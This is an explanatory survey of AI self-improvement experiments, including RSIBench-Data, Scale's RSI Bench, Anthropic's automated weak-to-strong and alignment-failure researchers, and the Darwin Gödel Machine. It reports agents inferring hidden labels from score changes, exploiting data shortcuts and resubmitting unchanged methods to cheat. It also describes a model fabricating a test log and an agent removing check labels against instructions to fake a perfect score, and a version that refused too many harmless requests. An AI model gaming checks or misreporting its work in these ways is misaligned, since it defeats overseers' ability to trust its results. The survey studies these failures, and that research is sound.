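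The developers ran four agents on six tests, for a total of 24 runs. Two agents used Claude Code, one with Claude Opus 4.8 and one with Claude Sonnet 5. The other two used Codex, one with GPT-5.6 Sol and one with GPT-5.6 Terra. Three of the tests are versions of SWE-bench, a set of software engineering tasks. Another, Terminal-Bench, consists of tasks in a computer terminal.

| Test | Untouched model | Official scores after training | Runs in which a later attempt beat the first |
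|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12% | 33 to 46% | 1 of 4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7% | 5 to 22% | 2 of 4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0% | 1 to 9% | 1 of 4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.1% | 5.6 to 20.2% | 3 of 4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 61% | 52 to 65% | 4 of 4 |
| AIME 2026 | 30% | 33.3 to 53.3% | 3 of 4 |

In 20 of the 24 runs, the trained model scored higher than the untouched one, although some of the gains were only a few questions. So the agents could usually find helpful data, but this result doesn't show whether they got better at finding it from round to round.

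### Beating the first attempt

Across the six tests, a later attempt beat the first in 14 of 24 runs. This does not by itself show that the agents learned from their scores, because by the formula given earlier, the best of k attempts comes after the first with probability 1 − 1/k by chance alone. This holds even if attempts vary widely in quality, as long as the good ones are equally likely to come at any point in the run.

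The runs had between 2 and 15 attempts with a valid score, with a median of 4.5. For 4.5 attempts, the formula gives 78%, or about 19 of 24 runs. Any 24 runs with this range and median would have an expected count between 16 and 20, with a standard deviation of about 2. The actual count was 14, which is below the range of expected counts.

Ties explain a little of the shortfall, because a later attempt that only equals the first doesn't beat it. They are common when a test has 100 tasks and the model solves few of them. If four attempts each solve 5% of the tasks on average and their errors are independent, ties lower the chance that a later one beats the first from 75% to 69%.

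The agents' decisions about when to stop probably matter more. The median run lasted 6.6 hours, so most agents seem to have stopped long before the time limit. If an agent stops after two attempts in a row without a new record, a later attempt will beat the first in two thirds of its runs, or 16 of 24, even if its attempts never get better on average. If it stops after a single failure, this will happen in 12 of 24, so chance alone could easily produce 14.

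The number of agents that beat their first attempt also doesn't show how large the gains were. On GPQA Diamond, all four agents beat their first attempt, but the median gain was 4 points, and two of the four final models did worse than the untouched model. On SWE-bench Verified, only one agent beat its first attempt, but all four final models solved nearly three times as many tasks as the untouched model, or more. Most of that improvement came from the first dataset.

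### Falling short of the best attempt

In 23 of the 24 runs, the agent kept making attempts after its best one. The last attempt scored below the best in 18 of these runs and matched it in the other five. The developers conclude that agents do not consistently turn feedback into further gains.

These numbers only weakly support that conclusion. The last attempt could tie the best one or fall short of it, but by definition could not beat it, so the split between 18 and 5 mainly reflects how often scores tied.

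A run can also count as a loss even when the agent made progress. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's three valid attempts solved 7, 14 and 12 of the 89 tasks, so the last was worse than the best but better than the first. Comparing the last attempt with the first would be more informative, because neither is chosen for its high score.

Only one run ended on its best attempt. If the attempts had come in random order, about four to eight runs would have. The agents may have run out of good ideas, but the same pattern would appear if they continued after a success and stopped after a failure.

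On Terminal-Bench, each agent spent between $24 and $97 on training after reaching its best score. Keeping the best checkpoint prevents later attempts from lowering the final result, but an agent cannot know in advance whether one of them will do better. On AIME, an agent that stopped after a few failures would have missed the largest gain in the experiment.

### Gains too large for noise

AIME 2026 has 30 competition problems, and the model answers each one four times. None of Claude Sonnet 5's first eight valid attempts scored above 15%. The ninth reached 55.0% and the tenth 55.8%, and later ones scored between 47.5% and 55.8%. With 120 answers per score, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 6 points, so the 40-point jump is far too large to be measurement noise.

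At least four high scores followed eight low ones. In a random order, all four would come last only once in 495 runs, so Sonnet 5 had evidently found a better way of making data and kept using it. It is less clear that feedback led it to this method, because a new idea after eight failures can also be a lucky guess.

The untouched model scored 30%, so the first eight datasets had made it worse, and about half of the jump only reversed that loss. In the official evaluation, the best checkpoint scored 49.2%, 19 points above the untouched model. That gain is still about three times its standard error.

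Other gains came in small steps. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts scored 3, 4, 6, 6, 8, 7 and 9%. Neighbouring scores differ by at most two tasks out of 100, but scores in random order would rise this steadily only once in 420 runs. The developers picked this run out of 24 to illustrate progress, so the evidence is weaker than those odds imply.

Sol's changes in that run followed a clear logic. It began with transcripts of successful repairs, then added examples of reviewing, checking and submitting those repairs. The score fell to 7% when Sol used artificial submissions, then rose to 9% when it used real ones from successful transcripts.

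The form of the training examples can matter even more. In another run, on SWE-bench Verified, training on the final actions of each transcript gave a score of 39%, while training on every turn gave 8%. Other training settings also changed, so the form of the data may not explain the whole difference, but 31 points is too large a gap to be noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that repeated runs of the same agent on SWE-bench Verified vary with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. RSIBench-Data uses only a fifth of the tasks, which would raise the standard deviation to at least 3.4 points (1.5 × √5). At that level of noise, a difference of 5 points between two attempts could easily be chance.

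More careful work on each attempt may also help. When the developers ran Sonnet 5 on SWE-bench Verified a second time with a higher reasoning setting, its first-attempt score rose from 25% to 36% and its official score from 35% to 52%. It made one fewer attempt but spent $402 on training instead of $182, so the extra money may account for some of the gain.

### What the second evaluation can detect

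The official evaluation tests the best checkpoint again, so a lucky result in the first test doesn't carry over. One of Sonnet 5's checkpoints scored 64% on GPQA Diamond during the search but only 52% in the official evaluation, 9 points below the untouched model. With 100 questions, the difference between two evaluations of the same checkpoint has a standard error of at most about 7 points. A 12-point fall is therefore unusual for a checkpoint picked at random, but less surprising for one the agent picked because it had the highest score.

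Some checkpoints scored higher the second time. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 15.7% to 20.2% on Terminal-Bench and from 48.3% to 53.3% on AIME. Across the 12 runs on GPQA Diamond, AIME and Terminal-Bench, the two scores differed by an average of 3.9 points, almost as much as the median gain on GPQA Diamond.

The developers acknowledge that the search and the official evaluation used the same questions, so the experiment had no hidden score. A second evaluation can show that a high score came from a lucky test run, but not that it came from training data that happens to suit those questions. Picking the best of four or five checkpoints would probably cause little overfitting by itself. But the agents could also target their training data at the model's failures on the test, which give them more information than a score does.

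The developers also did not run an agent that prepared several datasets without seeing any scores. Without that comparison on an equal budget, it is unclear how much the feedback contributed, even to the large gains.

### Kimi K2.6 trains itself

In the 24 main runs, the agents trained a model much weaker than themselves. The developers also let Kimi K2.6, working in the Claude Code harness, prepare training data for itself. The test used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and the model solved 33% of them before this training. The agent was allowed 20 hours and $2,000. It made seven attempts, which took 12.3 hours and cost about $739.

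| Attempt | Training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 transcripts of solved coding tasks | None (stopped during training) |
| 2 | The same transcripts, with much shorter training | 8% |
| 3 | 300 short transcripts based on known correct repairs | 10% |
| 4 | Longer versions with more steps, and gentler training | 21% |
| 5 | 10 of the untouched model's own successful runs | 16% |
| 6 | One example of 39 tokens, with almost no effect on the weights | 22% |
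| 7 | 300 transcripts in a revised format | 21% |

The record rose from 8% to 22% but stayed 11 points below the model's score before training. The low starting point came partly from an error in the agent's conversion program for attempt 2, which dropped the results of the model's tool calls, so the model trained on broken conversations. Kimi K2.6 did useful work in finding and fixing the error.

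The agent designed attempt 6 to check whether training itself was harming the model. Because this attempt barely changed the model, it should have scored close to the untouched model's 33%, but it scored 22%. The 11-point gap is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance. The trained checkpoints may also have run under slightly different conditions from the untouched model. If so, attempts 4 and 7 should be compared with 22% rather than 33%, and may have done little harm. In either case, none of the datasets clearly improved the model, and the best of the seven attempts involved practically no training.

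The developers suggest that Kimi K2.6 was already too capable for an agent of its level to find data that would improve it. Their main runs fit this explanation. Gains over the untouched model were large on SWE-bench Verified, where that model scored 12%, and small or negative on GPQA Diamond, where it scored 61%.

### Why good training data is hard to find

A score on RSIBench-Data depends on more than skill at writing data. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoDataBench* that the agents also choose training settings, and that a fixed outside model writes the content of the examples. In their own benchmark, an agent writes a single training task, which they assess before any training. One requirement is that the target model should solve the task in some tries but not all, since a task it always or never solves is of little use in training.

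Five agents had 45 minutes to write each task. Only 15 to 25% of their tasks were in the required difficulty range, although the agents could call the target model to check. Those that were in range usually targeted the right weaknesses. So agents seem better at diagnosing what a model does wrong than at judging how hard a new task will be for it. If the same is true of the agents in RSIBench-Data, many of their datasets may have been too easy or too hard to teach the model much.

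Agents may also explore too narrowly. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* describes a similar loop in which agents choose training examples for a fixed model. In a typical run, the agent tried a new kind of selection rule in only about 2 of 10 rounds and adjusted the proportions of different data sources in the rest. A search like this would produce long flat stretches with an occasional jump, much like Sonnet 5's run on AIME. When the researchers had agents adapt methods from published papers, the share of moves to a new kind of rule rose from 27% to 67%.

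Agents can sometimes improve on data that people have carefully chosen. In Hugging Face's *Autoresearch for Data*, an agent looked for a better mixture of training data than FineVision, which people had built and compared with alternatives using more than 200,000 processor hours. The average score rose from 58.8% to 62.8%. The agent also found flaws in the tests, so even a carefully built baseline can have unreliable scores.

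### Scale's RSI Bench

RSI Bench has a similar name to RSIBench-Data but comes from a different organisation, the AI data company Scale. It also covers more of the work of building a language model. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks from about 60 researchers. The tasks range from choosing training data and designing model architectures to making a finished model run faster. Each comes with a working baseline and up to 12 hours on an H100 processor.

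An agent can check its work with a validation script as often as it likes. When it stops or runs out of time, Scale copies its submission into a clean environment and scores it on a hidden test. The result is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved:

gap closed = (hidden score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline).

In one task, the baseline solves 11% of the problems and the best possible score is 100%. An agent that reaches 74% has closed (74 − 11)/(100 − 11), or 71%, of the gap. A submission worse than the baseline gets a negative score, as low as −100%, and an invalid one gets zero.

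Scale averaged three independent runs per task for each of 13 models instead of taking the best run, so the results have no selection effect. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, closing 29.7% of the gap, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. The next three models closed about 25 to 26%. These results are better evidence of real improvement than the official scores in RSIBench-Data because the final test is hidden, so overfitting to the validation script doesn't raise an agent's score.

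The order of the top models is less certain. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 2.3 points. If single runs on the same task vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 135 runs has a standard error of 1.7 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 2.4 points. The actual noise could be larger or smaller, but a lead this small is hard to interpret without a measured margin of error.

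Yi and Gosai attribute many of the failures to agents stopping early, testing the wrong ideas or looking for shortcuts. To prevent shortcuts, Scale has agents try to cheat on every new task before adding it to the benchmark, and the task's author must fix any weakness the agents find.

### Thirty per cent of what?

No model closed more than 6.2% of the gap on average in pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a language model. Yi and Gosai conclude that agents barely improve this stage, but the figure depends heavily on the best possible score, which they say is not always achievable.

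The best possible score on a task can be a loss of zero, which no model can reach on ordinary text because the next word is never fully predictable. Suppose such a task used the speedrun's target loss of 3.28 as its baseline. Fable 5 saved 17% of training steps in the speedrun, which would correspond to a loss about 0.03 lower by the rough conversion given there. That useful improvement closes only about 1% of the distance to zero. An average of 6.2% could therefore hide substantial progress on some pre-training tasks.

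Agents look better on benchmarks that compare them with existing solutions. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat solutions built by people on all six engineering tasks. The other ten agents did much worse, and six of the 11 scored zero on the task of making a model run efficiently. Vals AI's *RSI Index* includes a data compression task with a strong existing program as its reference. Fable 5.2 compressed the data to 1.2505 bits per byte, within 1% of the reference's 1.2435, but scored 0.50. Depending on the scale, the same result can look close to expert level or like half of what is possible.

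A measure of the remaining gap is still useful for comparing models on the same tasks, as long as the end point stays fixed, but it is much less useful for judging how close agents are to expert researchers. To measure that, Scale would need human results on the same tasks with the same computing time.

### What lies between start and finish

RSI Bench compares the baseline with the final submission, so it cannot show whether an agent kept improving. Suppose one agent closes 30% of the gap with its first edit and then stops improving, while another closes 5% in each of six rounds. Both score 30%, but only the second has improved repeatedly and gives any reason to expect more from a longer run. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, another test of research agents, addresses this problem. An agent that starts behind may overtake a rival by using feedback better, and a single early score would miss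 this.

The final score also cannot show what the feedback contributed, which would take a comparison with independent tries on the same budget.

RSIBench-Data recorded intermediate scores but had no hidden test, while RSI Bench uses its hidden test to score only the final submission. Scale could combine the two approaches fairly simply by saving every version that sets a new record on the validation script, then scoring them all on the hidden test after the run. The agent would never see those scores, so the test would stay hidden, and rising scores across the saved versions would be direct evidence of repeated improvement.

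## Anthropic's automated researchers on weak-to-strong supervision

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents looked for a better training method, rather than better training data as in RSIBench-Data. The method was for training a model when the only labels come from a weaker one. Two researchers had scored 0.23 with existing methods, on a scale where 1 means that nothing is lost by using the weaker model's labels. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, but they could check their work against the final test without limit.

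### Learning from a weaker teacher

People train chatbots partly by rating their answers, which works only while they can tell good answers from bad ones. They may be unable to judge a million lines of complicated code from a future model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed studying this problem with a small model in the place of the human supervisor. Their experiment has three steps:

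1. Train a small model, the teacher, on correct labels.
2. Let the teacher label new examples, mistakes included, and train a larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that copies all its teacher's answers, including the errors, scores 0, and one that does worse than its teacher scores below 0.

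A student can beat its teacher because it already learned a lot about the task from its general training on text, so the labels only have to bring out that knowledge. With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap on language tasks. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of it.

Students also pick up their teacher's mistakes if they train for too long. Burns and colleagues found that using the correct labels to choose the best point to stop training raised PGR by about 0.05 on the preference task and 0.15 on language tasks. They call this cheating, because a real supervisor of a smarter model would not have the correct labels.

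Better methods have been hard to find. The research group EleutherAI tried several changes to the training procedure on 21 datasets, with a teacher from the same small model family that Anthropic later used. Only one change seemed to help consistently, and the evidence for it was weak.

### Nine agents and five days

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher model with 0.5 billion parameters and a student model with 4 billion. The student saw two chatbot answers and had to predict which one people preferred. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best scored 0.23 on performance gap recovered (PGR).

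They then started nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace without correct labels, and could share findings and code with the others. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned the PGR. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

The agents had more time than the two researchers, who spent about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time, if they worked eight hours a day. The researchers were also adapting known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The study did not include independent tries, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from feedback.

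One of the best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, relies on a simple kind of consistency. If a model prefers answer A when A comes first, it should still prefer A when B comes first. The method works as follows:

1. Search the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that separates the two answers consistently in both orders. This requires no labels.
2. Compare the pattern's verdicts with the teacher's labels. Give an example a high weight if they agree with confidence and a very low one if they disagree.
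3. Train the strong model once on a sample that favours the high-weight examples.
4. Make small random changes to the trained weights, and move in the direction that makes the model's answers more confident and more consistent.
5. Repeat everything with 16 seeds and average the predictions, leaving out the most extreme.

Step 4 scores each example by multiplying consistency by confidence. Suppose a model gives the answer shown first a 90% chance of being better. If the answers swap places and the model gives the new first answer a 10% chance, it is perfectly consistent, and the example scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. If it gives the new first answer a 90% chance too, it is favoring whichever answer comes first, and the example scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

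The researchers had given each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. A second team of nine agents started without separate directions and soon converged on a few ideas, mainly training the student on its own predictions. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), this team reached almost three times the human score, or a little under 0.7. The difference between the teams is large, but some of it could be chance because there was only one team of each kind.

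In informal development runs, more detailed guidance did not help, and agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. Without that requirement, they often ran a small experiment first and trained a full model only if the results supported the idea.

### A held-out test with unlimited feedback

The models did not train on the test questions, but the agents saw their PGR after every submission. PGR was therefore a visible score, and the experiment on chat preferences had no hidden one. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that "essentially our test set is a validation set".

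Luck alone cannot explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97. If the test has 2,000 questions and the gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 points, an accuracy of about 75% has a standard error of 1 point, or 0.05 in PGR. The best of 100 equally good submissions would then score about 0.12 too high, so a method with a true PGR of 0.85 could reach 0.97 by luck. Some agents also repeatedly trained many models with different seeds, picked the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. This can inflate the score more than choosing once.

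Agents also used changes in the score to infer the correct labels for the five questions they were least sure about. In the example above, five extra correct answers would add only 0.0125 to the PGR, but an agent that kept submitting could infer many more labels this way.

Other agents found shortcuts in the data. In a maths version of the task, where the student judges whether a solution is correct, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so an agent could use this rule and ignore the teacher. In a coding version, agents worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually right. They also ran the code to see whether it worked. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that relied on this kind of reward hacking.

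Limiting the number of submissions helped little. The hacks became rare only when agents were limited to about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work, and with any practical limit the agents simply chose their submissions more carefully. One reason may be that luck still inflates the best of 10 equally good submissions about 60% as much as the best of 100. Agents can also exploit a shortcut in the data without submitting repeatedly.

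The researchers had also included an out-of-distribution test, with questions from a different source or of a different difficulty. This test would have exposed a method that had memorised features of the old questions, but it missed some of the shortcuts because they worked on the new questions too. For example, the most common answer was still a good guess on the new maths problems, even though they came from a harder competition.

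### Did the methods work elsewhere?

Wen and colleagues tested two of the best methods from the chat task on maths and coding data that they had kept out of the search. They adjusted settings for the new data but did not change the methods. The record method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about double the human baseline for coding. The other reached 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on coding. It relied on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much poorer on coding.

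The maths result is the best evidence that the record method is a real improvement, because lucky seeds and leaked labels from the chat test cannot raise a maths score. The method's score dropped to 0.47 on coding, so the 0.97 does not represent its general performance.

When the researchers applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4 at production scale, the gain was only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report gives its PGR as 0.78, so the trial did not test the highest-scoring method.

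The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, then combines this with the strong model's own preference. Suppose the teacher prefers answer B and is right 60% of the time, while the strong model gives A a 70% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61,

so the corrected label favours A. If the strong model gives A only a 52% chance, the result is 0.42 and the label stays with B. Wen and colleagues found that Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked it only for a one-word choice, and suspect that letting it reason first would have worked better.

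Even a method with a high PGR on every dataset might not help people supervise a smarter model, whose mistakes and knowledge may be of a different kind. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) cite the experiment as an example of agents optimising an alignment metric. They argue that people still have to judge whether agents are improving the underlying property or only the metric, and that these judgements are often systematically wrong.

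### Ten alignment failures

Wen and colleagues had recommended using several datasets during the search and new ones afterwards. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a follow-up from August 2026, did both. In it, agents trained small open models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, with about 30 minutes of training per method.

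The visible score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much a method had closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They then took the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 1.25% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 54% but a geometric mean of 20%.

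Several rules made cheating harder. Agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions, so they could not change one answer and see how the score changed. They never saw the test questions and were not allowed to train on answers from a stronger model. Another copy of Claude read each method's code before training began.

The hidden score came from a further benchmark for each failure. The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor holds conversations designed to provoke the failure. They used the hidden scores to choose which methods to audit, but they didn't use the audit results to select anything, so those results have no selection effect.

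Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the visible benchmarks. For all ten failures, the method with the best visible score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods did better in almost all the audits, and they worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Later methods tended to score higher than earlier ones, so the agents were probably building on what they had learned.

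### How much of the climb carried over

Agents that optimised a single benchmark learned little of general use. One team closed 70.9% of the gap on a test of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. On two other tests of the same failure, its method closed 2.0% and −11.9%. Three teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark, had similar results.

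With several benchmarks, early gains carried over better than later ones. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods that ranked at different levels by visible score. The table shows the methods' audit scores, where lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
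| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For both failures, the winning method was about as safe as one from the middle of the ranking, so most of the later rise in the visible score had little effect on behaviour in the audit. With only four methods per failure, a slow further improvement would be hard to detect.

The methods behind these gains probably also made the models worse at following instructions. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their test of instruction-following had only 200 prompts and could miss a fall of 11 points. Scores on it fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these falls could be chance, but if rises and falls were independent and equally likely, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The true odds are less extreme because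 some of the methods started from the same model.

Refusing more requests is another easy way for a model to look safe. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, agents worked on ten failures at once. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed all the checks scored 21.6.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. This is far below the reward hacking rates reported for code, but those rates counted every visible gain that came without a hidden gain. In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One of these reached the top three for its failure, but none of the 39 became a reported result.

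### Comparison with human ideas

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea and worked on seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while the human ideas averaged 20%. The best human idea came much closer to the agents' best method, which did only 20% better.

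The researchers proposed about four methods per failure and could not test and revise them, whereas the agents scored about 150. If all of these methods had been equally promising, the agents would have produced the best one 97% of the time and won all seven comparisons about 80% of the time. The result therefore shows the value of many tries with feedback, but is weak evidence on whether agents have better ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not direct.

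A fairer test is whether agents do better when they start with a human idea and can improve it. They did about as well in 30 runs that started this way as in 30 runs without a human idea.

Different starting points made no clear difference either, although they had seemed to help a lot in April. On jailbreaks, the researchers ran seven teams with no human idea, seven with one shared idea and seven with five ideas, a different one for each agent. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead. The teams with five ideas searched more widely at first, but within about 20 methods their work was no more varied than that of the others. The April result may therefore have been partly due to chance, though the agents in April worked on a different problem and received vague directions instead of complete proposals.

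In the last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, so that score is probably somewhat inflated. Sonnet 5's own weights and harness stayed the same throughout.

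## Coding agents that rewrite their own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

Anthropic's agents improved other models while their own code stayed the same. But an agent's harness is ordinary software, so a coding agent can also edit its own. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. This program would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement, but such a proof is practically impossible for a real agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Each new version of the agent attempts programming tasks, and its score affects how often the system builds on it.

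### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The system starts with an archive that contains a single agent. This agent has one tool for running commands and another that can view or overwrite whole files. Each of the 80 rounds then has five steps:

1. The system draws a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
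3. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own code. The result is a new agent, the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and then a further set if it can still edit code.
5. A child that can still edit code joins the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent. The system discards the others.

The weights of the language model never change. For an agent with score α and n working children, the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

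1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5/5 = 0.10. One that solves 20% and has no children gets 0.047, so the system still picks it about half as often as the first. This gives weak agents a chance to contribute ideas that prove useful later. The ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench include two that scored lower than their parents.

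### From 20% to 50%

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. To save money, the system tested most agents on at most 60 of the 500 tasks. Only agents that solved over 40% of those and ranked in the top two were tested on a set of 200. Even if 80 equally good agents had all attempted 200 tasks, the best score would overstate their true quality by less than 9 points, so luck cannot explain the 30-point rise. OpenHands, a leading human-designed agent, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same model, slightly more than the best agent.

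On Polyglot, a set of 225 exercises in six programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. If the agent also solved 38% of those 50 tasks in the full-set test, it solved about 29% of the other 175, twice as many as the base agent. Three repeated runs on the 50 tasks averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

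The useful edits were mostly practical. The agent changed its code so that it could view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage instead of the whole file. It also started retrying when its first solution was empty or changed only the tests. Later versions made several attempts and used a model to pick the best. Extra attempts cost money, so part of the gain comes from spending more on each task.

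Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores below are for the 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Base agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

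The archive mattered most. Without it, one bad edit could hold back every later agent. Self-editing mattered less, since the version in which the base agent made all the edits still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system.

The remaining 11 points are weak evidence that the improved agents were also better at improving agents. The full run cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version with a fixed editor, and each was run only once on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, the difference is five tasks. A more convincing test would have the early and late editors work on the same agent with the same budget.

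### How well the gains transferred

The SWE-bench experiment had no hidden score. When o1 diagnosed a failure, it had access to the official tests, which the agent could not see. Zhang and colleagues inspected the edits and found no sign of memorised answers. Subtler overfitting is still possible, because the 200 tasks come from only three Python projects, with about three quarters from the web framework Django.

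Transfer is therefore a better test of whether the agent really improved. The researchers tested the final agents with other models and on the other benchmark.

| Agent developed on | Tested on | Base agent | Final agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
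| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent developed on SWE-bench transferred well. On Polyglot it nearly matched the agent developed there, so most of its gain was not specific to Django or Python. The agent developed on Polyglot did much worse with other models. Its last two gains were each about three tasks out of 225, which could easily be chance. That agent had run on o3-mini, and its edits may mainly have compensated for weaknesses that the Claude models did not share.

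In another run, the system used only Python tasks from Polyglot. The resulting agent did about as well in the other five languages as one developed on all six.

The base agent was deliberately simple, so it had a lot of room for improvement. It scored no higher with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that its crude tools limited the newer model's performance.

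### A faked test log and a disabled check

Zhang and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes fabricated tool use when its prompt had grown very long. This behavior came from the model itself rather than from a self-edit. In one log, the model wrote out a command, a report that six tests had passed and a running time of 0.001 seconds, without running anything.

The researchers then did a separate 150-round run to see whether the Darwin Gödel Machine could remove the habit. They marked every real tool call in the log with special labels. A model that imitates a tool call tends to copy the labels too, so they checked for labels in the model's own text. Each agent worked on three tasks and could score up to 2 points per task, first for avoiding invented calls and then for using real tools throughout.

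One agent reached an average of 1.67 through legitimate changes, such as deleting invented calls from the output. Another got a perfect 2.0 through reward hacking, after only two edits in its line of descent. The second edit removed the labels from the log, against instructions not to change them, so the check found nothing even though the model still invented tool calls.

A comment in the edited code describes the change as "Use structured format instead of text markers". This sounds like routine tidying, so the edit doesn't show whether the model foresaw its effect on the score. The agents could not see the checking code in this run, and Zhang and colleagues found that such exploits were more common when agents could see it.

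### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), which appeared a month before the Darwin Gödel Machine, describes a simpler loop in which the best agent so far always makes the next edit. The loop also favors cheaper, faster agents when ranking them. The score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 53% over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000.

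Scores rose unevenly, and the version just before the record scored only 27%. A score based on 50 tasks also has a standard error of up to 7 points. The first three versions averaged 16% and the last seven about 45%, so the lasting gain was probably closer to 29 points than to 36. In a separate run on AIME and GPQA Diamond, the agent improved little. It often passed the question to o3-mini, which already did well on these tests by itself.

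### Choosing parents by their descendants

Both systems assume that an agent with a high score will also produce good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants, and found that the first was a poor guide to the second. In runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. For the Self-Improving Coding Agent, it was 0.44 on the SWE-bench tasks and 0.27 on Polyglot.

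Their alternative is to judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The system adds up the tasks that the whole clade has passed and failed:

clade score = passed / (passed + failed).

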